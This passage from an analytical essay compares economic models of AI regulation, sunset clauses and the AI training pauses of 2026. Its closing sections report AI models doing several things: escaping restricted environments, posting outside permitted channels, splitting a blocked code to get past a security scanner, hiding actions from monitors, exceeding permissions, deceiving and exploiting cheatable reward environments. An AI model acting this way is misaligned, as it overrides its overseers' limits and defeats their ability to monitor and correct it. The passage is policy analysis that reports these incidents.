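These cases don't support a single value of R for all laws. A government can change a date or a threshold within a year if companies press for it. Public attitudes and an industry's structure are harder for it to change, whether or not a statute is involved. Rinehart's fifth premise is therefore too strong as a general claim, but reasonable for laws that create new industries, institutions or habits.

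### Pre-emption, moratoria, licences and treaties

The four tests for AI developments also apply to proposals for governing them. The entries in this table are judgements about typical versions of each proposal, and the details of a real proposal could change those judgements.

| Commitment | Who could reverse it | How fast | At what cost | How much reversal restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company | Days | Some loss of trust | Nearly all of the company's freedom |
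| Federal law that overrides state AI laws | Congress and the president | Years | New state laws and enforcement staff | States' powers, but not the lost years of experience |
| Moratorium on training large models | The government that imposed it | Days in law, months in practice | Restarting projects and rehiring staff | The ability to train, but not the lost time |
| Licensing of developers | The legislature; the agency for details | Months for details, years for the system | Losses for firms that relied on their licences | Open entry, though some would-be rivals will have gone |
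| Treaty with an exit clause | Any member, for itself | Often six months to a year | Damaged relations, and a possible race | National freedom, but perhaps not the treaty |

Company pledges are the easiest to undo. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

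Federal pre-emption of state AI laws is itself a commitment, although it is sometimes presented as a way to avoid premature regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. The ban would have spared companies from having to follow fifty sets of rules. But Congress would have given up the chance to compare the results of different state laws, and no state could have responded if AI caused unexpected harm in the third year. Someone who wants to preserve options should prefer a shorter ban, or one that takes effect only alongside a federal standard.

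A moratorium is easier to end than a licensing system because fewer people have a stake in keeping it. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding in December 2017 under a new review process. Researchers lost about three years, but no industry had come to depend on the pause. A licence can become a valuable asset. New York's taxi licences sold for more than $1 million in 2014, and when ride-hailing apps destroyed most of their value, drivers who had borrowed to buy them faced ruin. Banning the sale of AI licences would reduce this problem, but a licensed company would still have a reason to oppose opening the market to others.

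Leaving a treaty can be easier than returning to it. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, six months after giving notice, and the treaty collapsed. Its first departure from the Paris climate agreement, in November 2020, did less damage. It could rejoin in February 2021 because nearly 200 other members had kept the agreement going. A treaty on AI between two or three leading countries would be more like the nuclear treaty, so analysts should worry more about how to rebuild it after a member leaves than about members being unable to leave.

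### Sunset clauses

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Romano wants one in every financial law that Congress passes in a crisis, with a review after five or six years. By then people should understand the causes of the crisis better and have seen what the law does. The clause also means that supporters of the law need a majority to keep it, whereas normally its critics need one to remove it.

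Romano doesn't think an expiry date is enough, because busy legislators may renew a law without looking at it. She would also write the criteria for success into the law, appoint an expert panel to apply them, and set a timetable that brings the panel's advice to a vote even if the responsible committees ignore it.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, objects that the financial industry would use the reviews to weaken laws that Congress could only have passed in a crisis, and that agencies correct bad provisions over time anyway. Romano replies that unions and public pension funds also have political influence, and that a public review in Congress is harder to capture than an agency's private dealings with the industry. She adds that the correction Coffee cites, to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, took eight years and required an act of Congress. Her reply about competing interests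 may be less convincing for AI, because it isn't clear that the people AI might harm have organisations as strong as the pension funds.

Legislators may avoid sunset clauses because they don't want to hand control of a law to their successors, and they may take the suggestion of an expiry date as an insult to their work (*Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation*, The Regulatory Review, 2013). But *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass.

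In the late 1970s, 35 American states passed sunset laws for their agencies, and Romano reports that more than twenty states still had some active form of review. The reviews abolished some agencies, none of them major, and improved how others worked. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that a Texas state commission reviewed 13 bodies in 2024 and 2025, and that the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations. Sunset reviews seem to improve agencies more often than they abolish them. Expiry dates in federal tax law may do neither, because Congress renews temporary tax breaks so routinely that people call them "extenders".

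Statistical studies are more favourable to sunset provisions, but they deserve some suspicion. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compares the fifty states and finds that sunset provisions are the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. This doesn't show that they improve regulation, since a clause that removed good and bad rules alike would also reduce the amount. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Ryan Quandt summarises his study with Tanner Jones, which used about 60 years of data and associates sunset laws with a rise of about 27% in a state's income per person within ten years. An effect that large from reviewing state agencies is hard to believe, and the estimate shrinks considerably when the researchers leave out states without a good match for comparison.

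The Cicero Institute's *New Research* is more useful on design. It describes Tennessee as the clearest success: an agency's new rules there expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Quandt concludes that rules must have a real chance of lapsing. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How States Can Set Effective Sunset Dates for Tax Incentives* (2020) adds that expiry dates work best when officials evaluate a programme before it expires. Oregon, for example, makes nearly all its tax credits expire every six years.

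An expiry date can also end a good law. In the licensing example, it lowered the right-hand side of the inequality to 8.8, just below the 10 lost by waiting. If letting a worthwhile law expire loses 80 of its 100 in value, each percentage point of risk adds 0.6 × 0.01 × 80, or about 0.5, to the expected loss. The expiry date therefore justifies acting now only if the chance of such a lapse is below about 2.5%. When a lapse would do serious harm, a review that ends in a compulsory vote might be safer than automatic expiry.

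Companies may also delay spending on a rule that might disappear. Pindyck observes that the delay makes a policy more reversible, because less of its cost is sunk by the review date. But the policy also achieves less in its early years. Under an AI law, a company might put off building a secure facility for its models' weights until it knew the requirement would last.

Romano's five or six years may also be too long for AI. If AI systems could take over much of AI research within two years, as some forecasters expect, the first review might come after the most important decisions. A review after one year would be more timely, but officials would have less evidence by then.

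### Delegated definitions and regulatory experiments

Legislators can also make the details of a law easier to change. The EU AI Act, for example, lets the Commission adjust the computing threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". An American agency that lacks time for the usual consultation can sometimes issue an *interim final rule*, which takes effect at once and which the agency may revise after public comment. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) includes such rules among its second-best strategies for new technologies under existing law.

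Delegation works only if the agency has enough time and staff. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, called for 400 sets of rules, and agencies had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. Romano suspects legislators delegate partly so they can blame somebody else if the policy fails.

In a *regulatory experiment*, the regulator adopts a rule partly to find out what it does. Suppose a trial rule has equal chances of gaining 40 and losing 50. If it must stay for ever, its expected value is −5. If the regulator can drop it after a year, losing only 10 in the bad case, its expected value is 15. Spitzer and Talley (2014), in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, argue that agencies should be able to count this option to abandon a rule as a benefit. American courts have been sceptical, and have arguably discouraged agencies from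 doing so. Spitzer and Talley find no principled reason for the courts' position, but their model suggests that both sides are biased, with regulators plausibly too eager to experiment in the field and judges too reluctant to let them.

An experiment can settle whether to keep a rule. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had long restricted short selling, a way to bet that a share price will fall. In 2005 it suspended the restriction for about a third of a large group of shares and kept it for the rest. After comparing the two groups, it abolished the restriction in 2007, but it brought back a narrower version in 2010 after the financial crisis.

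Policy experiments can go on indefinitely. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End*, the economist Scott Wallsten describes a scheme under which American companies share radio frequencies with the military. Regulators called it an experiment, partly because cable and mobile companies disagreed about how it should work. More than ten years later, the two sides still can't agree on how to measure its success, and companies that invested under its rules are asking the government not to change them. Wallsten argues that a programme creates supporters faster than it creates evidence. Doing nothing could have the same effect, since companies also invest on the assumption that a technology will remain unregulated.

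An experiment with AI also requires that somebody can withdraw the system being tested. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani model an activity that is tested before approval and that the regulator can stop later if enough bad news arrives. A licence for a hosted model could work this way, because the developer can switch the model off. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so all the useful testing would have to happen before they were released.

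Wallsten gives two examples of American pilots that did end. The patent office let one expire in December 2024 after extending it repeatedly since 2013. That pilot had never gained supporters strong enough to save it. Texas closed a health-insurance project in 2025 after arranging other cover for its members. A government that wanted to test AI licensing could follow Texas's example by deciding, before any company applies, which results would end the scheme, who would have to prove them, and what would happen to companies that already held licences.

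## Learning by waiting and learning by using AI

The inequality B < p × H × L × R contains a single L, so it assumes that a company or government learns as much about a harm by waiting as by going ahead. Since 2023, economists have published several models of AI regulation, with recommendations ranging from gradual adoption over decades to faster adoption than an ordinary cost-benefit test would support. The recommendations differ mainly because the economists make different assumptions about how people learn.

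### When time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Sectors that have switched by then will go back to the old technology if they can, but some cannot, and the damage there continues for ever. They mention the use of ChatGPT in secondary schools as an example of a change that may be impossible to undo.

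In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever come. That likelihood falls at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

A sector should switch when its gain this year is greater than the expected loss from being unable to switch back. If the technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

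**N − O > μ × λ × η × [O/(r − g) + (D − 1) × N/(r − G)]**

The terms are:

- N and O are a sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology.
- μ is the current probability that there will ever be a disaster.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one.
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- O/(r − g) is the value today of all the old-technology output that the sector would lose, where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of the old technology.
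- (D − 1) × N/(r − G) is the value today of the continuing damage. Each year's damage is D times the sector's output, which offsets part of it, and both grow at the new technology's rate, G.

This is the familiar inequality applied one year at a time, with the gain from switching a year earlier as B, μ as p, λ as L, η as R and the square bracket as H.

In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Solving their formula year by year gives this path, provided that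 no disaster happens:

| Year | Remaining chance of a disaster | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

With slower growth, no sector should switch for about 18 years, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it started 10% better, the first sectors should switch after about 10 years, but full adoption would come only about four years sooner, in year 39.

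### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

It seems odd that a technology would spread more slowly because it improves faster. One example is a sector in year 30 where damage would be twice its output, with all amounts measured relative to what the old technology would produce that year.

- With slower growth, the new technology adds 0.20 a year and the expected loss is 0.18, so the sector should switch.
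- With faster growth, it adds 0.72 a year but the expected loss is 1.20, so the sector should wait.

Faster growth makes the gain 3.6 times as large and the expected loss 6.7 times as large. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and that damage then grows faster. At a discount rate of 4%, the present value of a yearly loss that grows at 2.6% forever is about 71 times the first year's loss. If the loss grows at 3.8%, its present value is 500 times the first year's loss. The benefits of a safe technology would grow in the same way, but a short delay postpones only a small part of them.

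The result therefore depends heavily on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. At a discount rate of 6%, the same formula gives full adoption after about 24 years with faster growth and 31 with slower growth, so faster growth leads to earlier adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. Their result justifies caution about technologies whose harms are large, permanent and proportional to their power, but it doesn't show that rapid progress in general is a reason for delay.

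The dates are even less reliable. The growth rates come from a consultancy's forecast, and the 20% chance of disaster is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Acemoglu and Lensman give no source for the range of damage, and they advise readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

They also explain why companies would adopt the technology too early, since each counts only the damage it would suffer itself. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, because the most harmful uses can be profitable. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still make money for social media platforms. A tax at the same rate on every sector would delay adoption but couldn't correct the order. Governments could correct it by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until they know more, while allowing it in others.

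### When only use reveals the danger

Many people in the AI industry think that the most important harms appear only when AI systems are used. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn".

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines when that argument works. In its model, a planner chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit of b per period. AI is harmful with probability m, in which case full use also causes damage of d, which is greater than b. If AI is harmful, the probability that the planner finds out after the first period equals the share of the economy that used it, so it rises from zero with no use to one with full use.

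Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers have a fixed chance of finding the harm however many people use AI. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even if she expected to learn nothing, because b is greater than m × d. A pessimist is one who wouldn't. The table shows how the prospect of learning affects first-period use:

| | Reversible use | Irreversible use |
|---|---|---|
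| Learning by use | More | Less for an optimist, more for a pessimist |
| Learning in the lab | No effect | Less for an optimist, no effect for a pessimist |

These are tendencies, and a planner who is very optimistic or very pessimistic may not change her choice at all.

Suppose that use is reversible. If everyone uses AI in the first period, the planner expects b − md in that period, and she continues in the second only if AI proves harmless. With β as the value today of 1 received next period, the total is b − md + β(1 − m)b. This is positive if

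**m < (1 + β)b/(d + βb)**

If b is 1, d is 3 and β is 0.9, the limit is about 49%. For a planner who expected to learn nothing, it would be 33%. Between 33% and 49%, a planner who expects to learn should accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe. The 2024 draft's formula for the limit has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 90%, but the draft's expression for expected value gives 49%.

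If use is irreversible, the planner can expand it later but not reduce it. She will expand to full use if no bad news comes, and her expected value from an initial share x is

(b − md)(x + β) + βm(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The last part is the value of learning. It is zero if nobody uses AI, because the planner learns nothing, and also zero if everybody does, because she can no longer act on what she learns. It is highest when half the economy uses AI. The best initial share is

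**x = 1/2 + (b − md)/(2βm(d − b))**

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and the resulting expected value is positive. The next table uses the same numbers as before.

| Chance of harm | Best first-period use if nothing will be learned | If use teaches and is reversible | If use teaches and is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
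| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the chance of harm is 30%, an optimist who can't reverse AI use should hold back part of the economy in case the news is bad. At 35%, a pessimist should allow some use that she would otherwise forbid, because she might learn that the rest of the economy can safely follow. If use is irreversible, this second argument applies only when the chance of harm is between about 33% and 37.5%, compared with 33% to 49% if use is reversible.

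Suppose use is irreversible and researchers have a chance λ of finding the harm in a laboratory. An optimist should then wait when b − md is less than m × β(d − b) × λ, which is the inequality from the worked example with R = 1. At a 30% chance of harm, she should wait if the laboratory has more than about a 19% chance of finding the harm.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* presents the paper as turning the precautionary argument "on its head" and removing any reason to delay. In the model, that holds only if use is reversible. Gans (2024) is more careful in the newspaper column *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, concluding that small-scale experiments should be used to look for harms while it is still possible to limit them.

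### Two kinds of learning in the worked example

If waiting and acting teach different amounts, the worked example (10 at once, then a gain of 100 or, with a 20% chance, a loss of 300) needs two values of L. Let L(wait) be the chance of discovering the harm in time by waiting, and L(use) the chance of discovering it by going ahead. Then

Waiting = 20 + 60 × L(wait)

Acting now = 30 + 60 × L(use) × (1 − R)

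and delay pays when

**B < p × H × [L(wait) − L(use) × (1 − R)]**

If the two chances are equal, the bracket becomes L × R and the rule reduces to the original one. But the bracket can be negative. Suppose waiting has a 20% chance of revealing the harm, use has an 80% chance, and R is 0.25. The bracket is then 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the right-hand side is −24. The prospect of learning is now a reason to act, as is the 10 that the company would lose by waiting. Acting is worth 66 and waiting is worth 32.

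If R is 1, however, nothing the company would learn from use has value for this decision, because the company could no longer act on it. The right-hand side is then 60 × 0.2 = 12, and waiting is slightly better. So someone who says that we must release AI to learn about it needs to show both that we will learn more from use than from study and that we could still act on what we learn.

A trial with a limited number of users may be better than either choice. Suppose that 10% of the intended users try the product during the waiting period. The company earns 10% of the immediate benefit and exposes people to 10% of the harm, which it may be unable to reverse. If L(trial) is the chance that the trial reveals the harm, the trial is worth

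21 + L(trial) × (60 − 6R)

The best choice depends on how the company learns and whether it can reverse the step:

| Chance of discovering the harm | R | Wait | Trial | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, whatever the company does | 1 | **50** | 48 | 30 |
| 20% by waiting, 70% in a trial, 80% in full use | 1 | 32 | **59** | 30 |
| The same | 0.25 | 32 | 62 | **66** |

The trial does well in the second row because it reveals almost as much as full use while exposing far fewer people. If it revealed only a tenth as much as full use, as Gans's model would imply, L(trial) would be 8% and the trial would be worth about 25, less than waiting.

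### How much a trial can reveal

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first few users teach the most, whereas Gans assumes the opposite. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to some of the population, observe what happens and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the early release is reversible.

The best size for the trial depends on the expected cost of each extra tester and how much each one adds to the chance of learning something useful. Suppose that testing on 10% of the population would certainly produce useful information, and that testing on 2.5% would have an even chance of doing so. Each tester costs society an expected 10, and the information is worth an expected 1 for each person in the population, because it may show that full release is worthwhile. Guerreiro and colleagues' formula then gives a trial with 2.5%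 of the population. If the information were worth 2 per person, the formula would give the full 10%.

The right assumption depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice in one conversation in a hundred, a few thousand conversations will show it. If it causes a serious crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has less than a 10% chance of including a case. The trial would need about 30,000 users for a 95% chance, and someone would still have to recognise that the chatbot was responsible.

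Trials can also be unrepresentative. If a company gives a new model only to approved organisations, it will learn how well-meaning professionals use the model but not how criminals would. Some effects also take longer to appear than any trial lasts. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by assuming that short-run harm is an imperfect guide to long-run harm. Under that assumption, a developer may reasonably withdraw a product after a trial that found little harm, if enough uncertainty remains.

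They doubt that taxes would lead developers to test enough. A tax on actual damage works if the developer and the government agree about the risks. But a developer that thinks harm is unlikely will expect to pay little tax, and will release too soon. The government could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed, but the developer would have a reason to exaggerate its worries, because the correct tax is lower for a more pessimistic developer.

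The alternative is a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether a system may go on general release at once or must have a limited trial, and after a trial it decides whether to approve or withdraw the system. The regulator needs a sound estimate of the risk but doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs. The model uses society's beliefs to evaluate the outcome and assumes that the developer is more optimistic. If the regulator is too fearful, the rule will keep good products off the market.

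Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of such a trial. They treat a fully irreversible release as a special case in which the future has no weight, so testing has no value. This goes too far, because even if publishing a model's weights is irreversible, a company can first run a reversible trial on its own servers.

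The public also learns from a trial only what the company discloses. In Buhai's model of product releases, a firm that wants to protect its reputation does best to stop publishing information about performance and safety at certain times, including before a major release. The model considers the firm's interests, not harm to society, but it gives a reason to require companies by law to publish trial results.

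Trials can be worthwhile for a firm even when there is no danger to the public. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a working paper from a venture capital firm, considers a business that can install an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. Faster progress is a reason to postpone full installation if the installed system would benefit from only a small part of that progress. A pilot is better than waiting if the skills that staff acquire are worth more than the pilot costs. Acemoglu and Lensman also advise starting slowly, but Tewari's reason is the risk of obsolescence, most of which disappears if the system is easy to upgrade.

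### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People usually learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a firm that decides in each period how far to develop or deploy a technology. The firm can raise this level but never lower it. It learns as the level rises and as time passes, and what it learns from one may depend on the other. For example, a side effect may become visible only after enough people have used the technology for long enough.

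The firm is more eager than society to use the technology, because it ignores some of the harm or receives an outsized share of the gains. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, which isn't sure how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. The regulator could tax the technology, cap its use or do both.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would take the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows by then, and forbids the firm to go further. Good news raises the limit, and bad news can stop it from rising. A rough version based on Gans's pessimist would hold use at 46% in the first period, then allow full use if no harm had appeared. If harm had appeared, the limit would stay at 46%, since the firm can't go back.

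They prove two theorems about this policy:

- **It is robust.** For any policy, imagine the way of learning that would produce the worst result for society. No other policy has a better worst result than the adaptive speed limit. This remains true if the regulator is also unsure of the firm's preferences.
- **It is the only such policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.** This holds when the regulator is unsure about both things and the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Other robust policies have the same limit but add payments or charges that the regulator would later want to change.

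The first theorem holds because the regulator can never guarantee more than it could achieve by controlling the technology itself, since the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The speed limit achieves at least as much as direct control. A firm that reaches the limit does what the regulator would have done. If a firm is keener on the technology than society is but still stops short, it must have a good reason, and society benefits from its restraint. A tax might instead discourage a firm from going up to a limit that the regulator thinks is safe.

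"Robust" here refers only to uncertainty about the firm. The regulator still has to know its own prior beliefs, how evidence should change them, and the gains and losses to society. If it underestimates the danger, its limit will be too high. It must also be able to observe the technology's level and enforce a cap on it. That is realistic for a hosted model, since the developer controls how many people use it, but much harder for published weights, because nobody can count the copies. If the level means capability rather than use, the regulator needs a way to measure capability, and the computing power used in training is only a rough substitute.

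The model also includes only one firm. If competitors can ignore a limit on one company, the regulator learns less from the limit and it provides less protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. They do show that the results still hold if people can also reduce the harm over time, for instance through safety research or new laws. That possibility gives the regulator a second reason to go slowly.

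### Matching the assumption to the harm

The models give different advice partly because they describe different situations.

| Model | What teaches | Can people go back? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | In some sectors | Start late, with the least dangerous uses |
| Gans | Use, in proportion to its extent | Either | Use AI widely if people can go back, and partially or not at all if they can't, unless harm is unlikely |
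| Guerreiro and colleagues | Use, with most of the lessons coming early | Yes | Try risky systems on a limited group, then decide |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Time and use | No | Cap the technology and adjust the cap as evidence arrives |

No single row describes AI as a whole. Testers can often discover before release whether a model can find flaws in hospital software, so delay is useful if somebody does the testing. Effects on human behaviour are harder to discover this way because, as Gans points out, laboratory tests can reveal a product's direct effects but may miss what happens once everyone adapts to it. Generative AI could make school assessments harder and discourage pupils, but it could also give them a personal tutor. A school system would learn more from a trial in some of its schools than from another year of discussion, provided it kept a comparison group and could still teach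 without AI afterwards.

For open weights, R is close to 1, so most of the useful learning has to happen before publication. Testers could remove the safeguards from a private copy, as attackers would, and see what the model can do without them.

Loss of human control is the hardest case for learning by using AI. If it happened, people would discover the harm by causing it, and nobody could reverse it. Supporters of gradual development reply that people can see early signs in weaker systems of what stronger ones will do. This is a good argument for raising capability in small steps, but it works only if the danger is visible at lower levels of capability. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow that later evidence may change the meaning of earlier signals, and the regulator may not know in advance whether a period without visible problems is reassuring.

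The same doubt applies to the example in Acemoglu and Lensman, in which 20 years without a disaster reduce its probability from 20% to about 8%. If the technology was too weak to cause a disaster during the first 10 of those years, those years were no evidence of safety, and the probability should have fallen only to about 13%.

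## What delays in AI have taught so far

If people learn nothing by waiting, quasi-option value is zero and the case for delay needs another basis. The best-known proposal for a delay in AI never took effect, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back several pieces of work, mostly for about a month or less. Their reports give some idea of what people learn during a delay.

### The six-month pause that didn't happen

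In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter didn't ask for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on sale. According to The Guardian (2023), the letter failed to secure a pause, and its organiser, Max Tegmark, said he had never expected it to stop the companies. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) pointed instead to political events since the letter, such as hearings in the US Congress and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law.

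Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit that would also slow AI down, but they think the letter seems premature in hindsight. They argue that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that continued scaling has taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers.

The first reason is weak because a good outcome is only slight evidence that the risk was small. Suppose someone in 2023 thought the chance of disaster from the next three years of scaling was equally likely to be 2% or 20%. After three years without a disaster, she should still think there is a 45% chance that the 20% figure was right. Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper is also dated June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. That intrusion doesn't show that the letter was right either, because a pause that ended in September 2023 would probably have made little difference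 to it.

The second reason is better. Most of the failures that worried companies in 2026 involved AI agents that worked alone for hours or days, which GPT-4 could not reliably do. Researchers who had stopped at GPT-4 could not have observed those failures, so for these dangers L, the chance that waiting reveals the harm in time, was probably low. They might still have learned about the harms of GPT-4 itself during a pause, or used the time to prepare. Calling a pause "premature" is therefore reasonable as a judgment of how much researchers would have learned about later systems, but not of how dangerous it was to go ahead.

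### What companies held back in 2026

Most of what we know about the 2026 delays comes from the companies. Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* in July 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August and *Path to Astra* in September. Its later statements appear in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*.

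Several of the delays affected *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. An RL environment is a set of such tasks and the software that runs and scores them.

| What the company held back | For how long | What it learned | How it learned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to Anthropic's RL environments, from April | About a month | More than 10% of the environments had faults | Review and testing | Anthropic |
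| Staff access to an OpenAI model built for long tasks | Not stated | The model evaded restrictions in ways that earlier tests had missed | Use by staff, before the delay | OpenAI |
| RL training of OpenAI's latest models intended for release, and its largest planned RL run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | Its next model, Astra, could attack well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Tests of Astra | OpenAI |
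| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments, in August | Several weeks, and longer for some | No specific finding reported, but Anthropic built a new safeguard | Not applicable | Anthropic |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, in September | 11 days | Unknown software flaws let agents escape from test environments | AI agents attacking OpenAI's defences | The Tribune |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI cancelled this version | The model did not reliably stay within its permissions | Tests before release | The Citizen |

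In these cases, the companies learned by running AI models under controlled conditions or by examining what the models had already done. They learned nothing from the passage of time alone, unlike in Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model.

Companies also spent much of the time on repairs. OpenAI's August report on its two-week halt mainly lists improvements, such as stronger barriers between test environments and the internet. Repairs can justify a delay by making a harm less likely or less severe, but they are not part of quasi-option value, which comes only from knowledge that might change a later decision.

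OpenAI learned more about Astra's hacking ability by testing it. On 7 August the company thought that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and by 1 September it had concluded that the model had reached that level. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Outside the automated tests, experts watched Astra find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them to take control of the computer. OpenAI released the model in September but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

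GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of test results changing a release decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and for telling users what it had done. S2P Mag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor in some internal tests. OpenAI gave up an October launch but kept the model. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) notes that the company may use its base for further training.

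OpenAI's 11-day pause in September began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The delay therefore revealed weaknesses in other organisations' defences as well as OpenAI's.

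In April, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments, though training could continue. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. To study the effects, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment revealed a possible cause of dangerous behaviour without exposing any outside system to that behaviour.

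Companies may usually learn less from a pause than these results suggest. Most of the delays followed a specific warning, so the companies knew roughly where to look. A pause that starts on a fixed date, with nothing in particular to investigate, might teach them less. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argues that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period.

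The pauses were also narrow. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* observes that both companies stopped only the work they couldn't trust, which is far less than campaigners mean by a pause. The companies chose what to publish, and Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak. Outside checks have been limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

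### What people learned only by running the systems

OpenAI's model for long tasks had passed through the company's existing tests before staff began to use it. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already copied the method. In another, a security scanner blocked a password-like code, so the model split the code in two and reassembled it later. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

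OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from these failures and replayed some of the original tasks with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be minor. OpenAI had learned what to test for from use by a limited number of staff, which is similar to learning from a trial in Guerreiro and colleagues' model.

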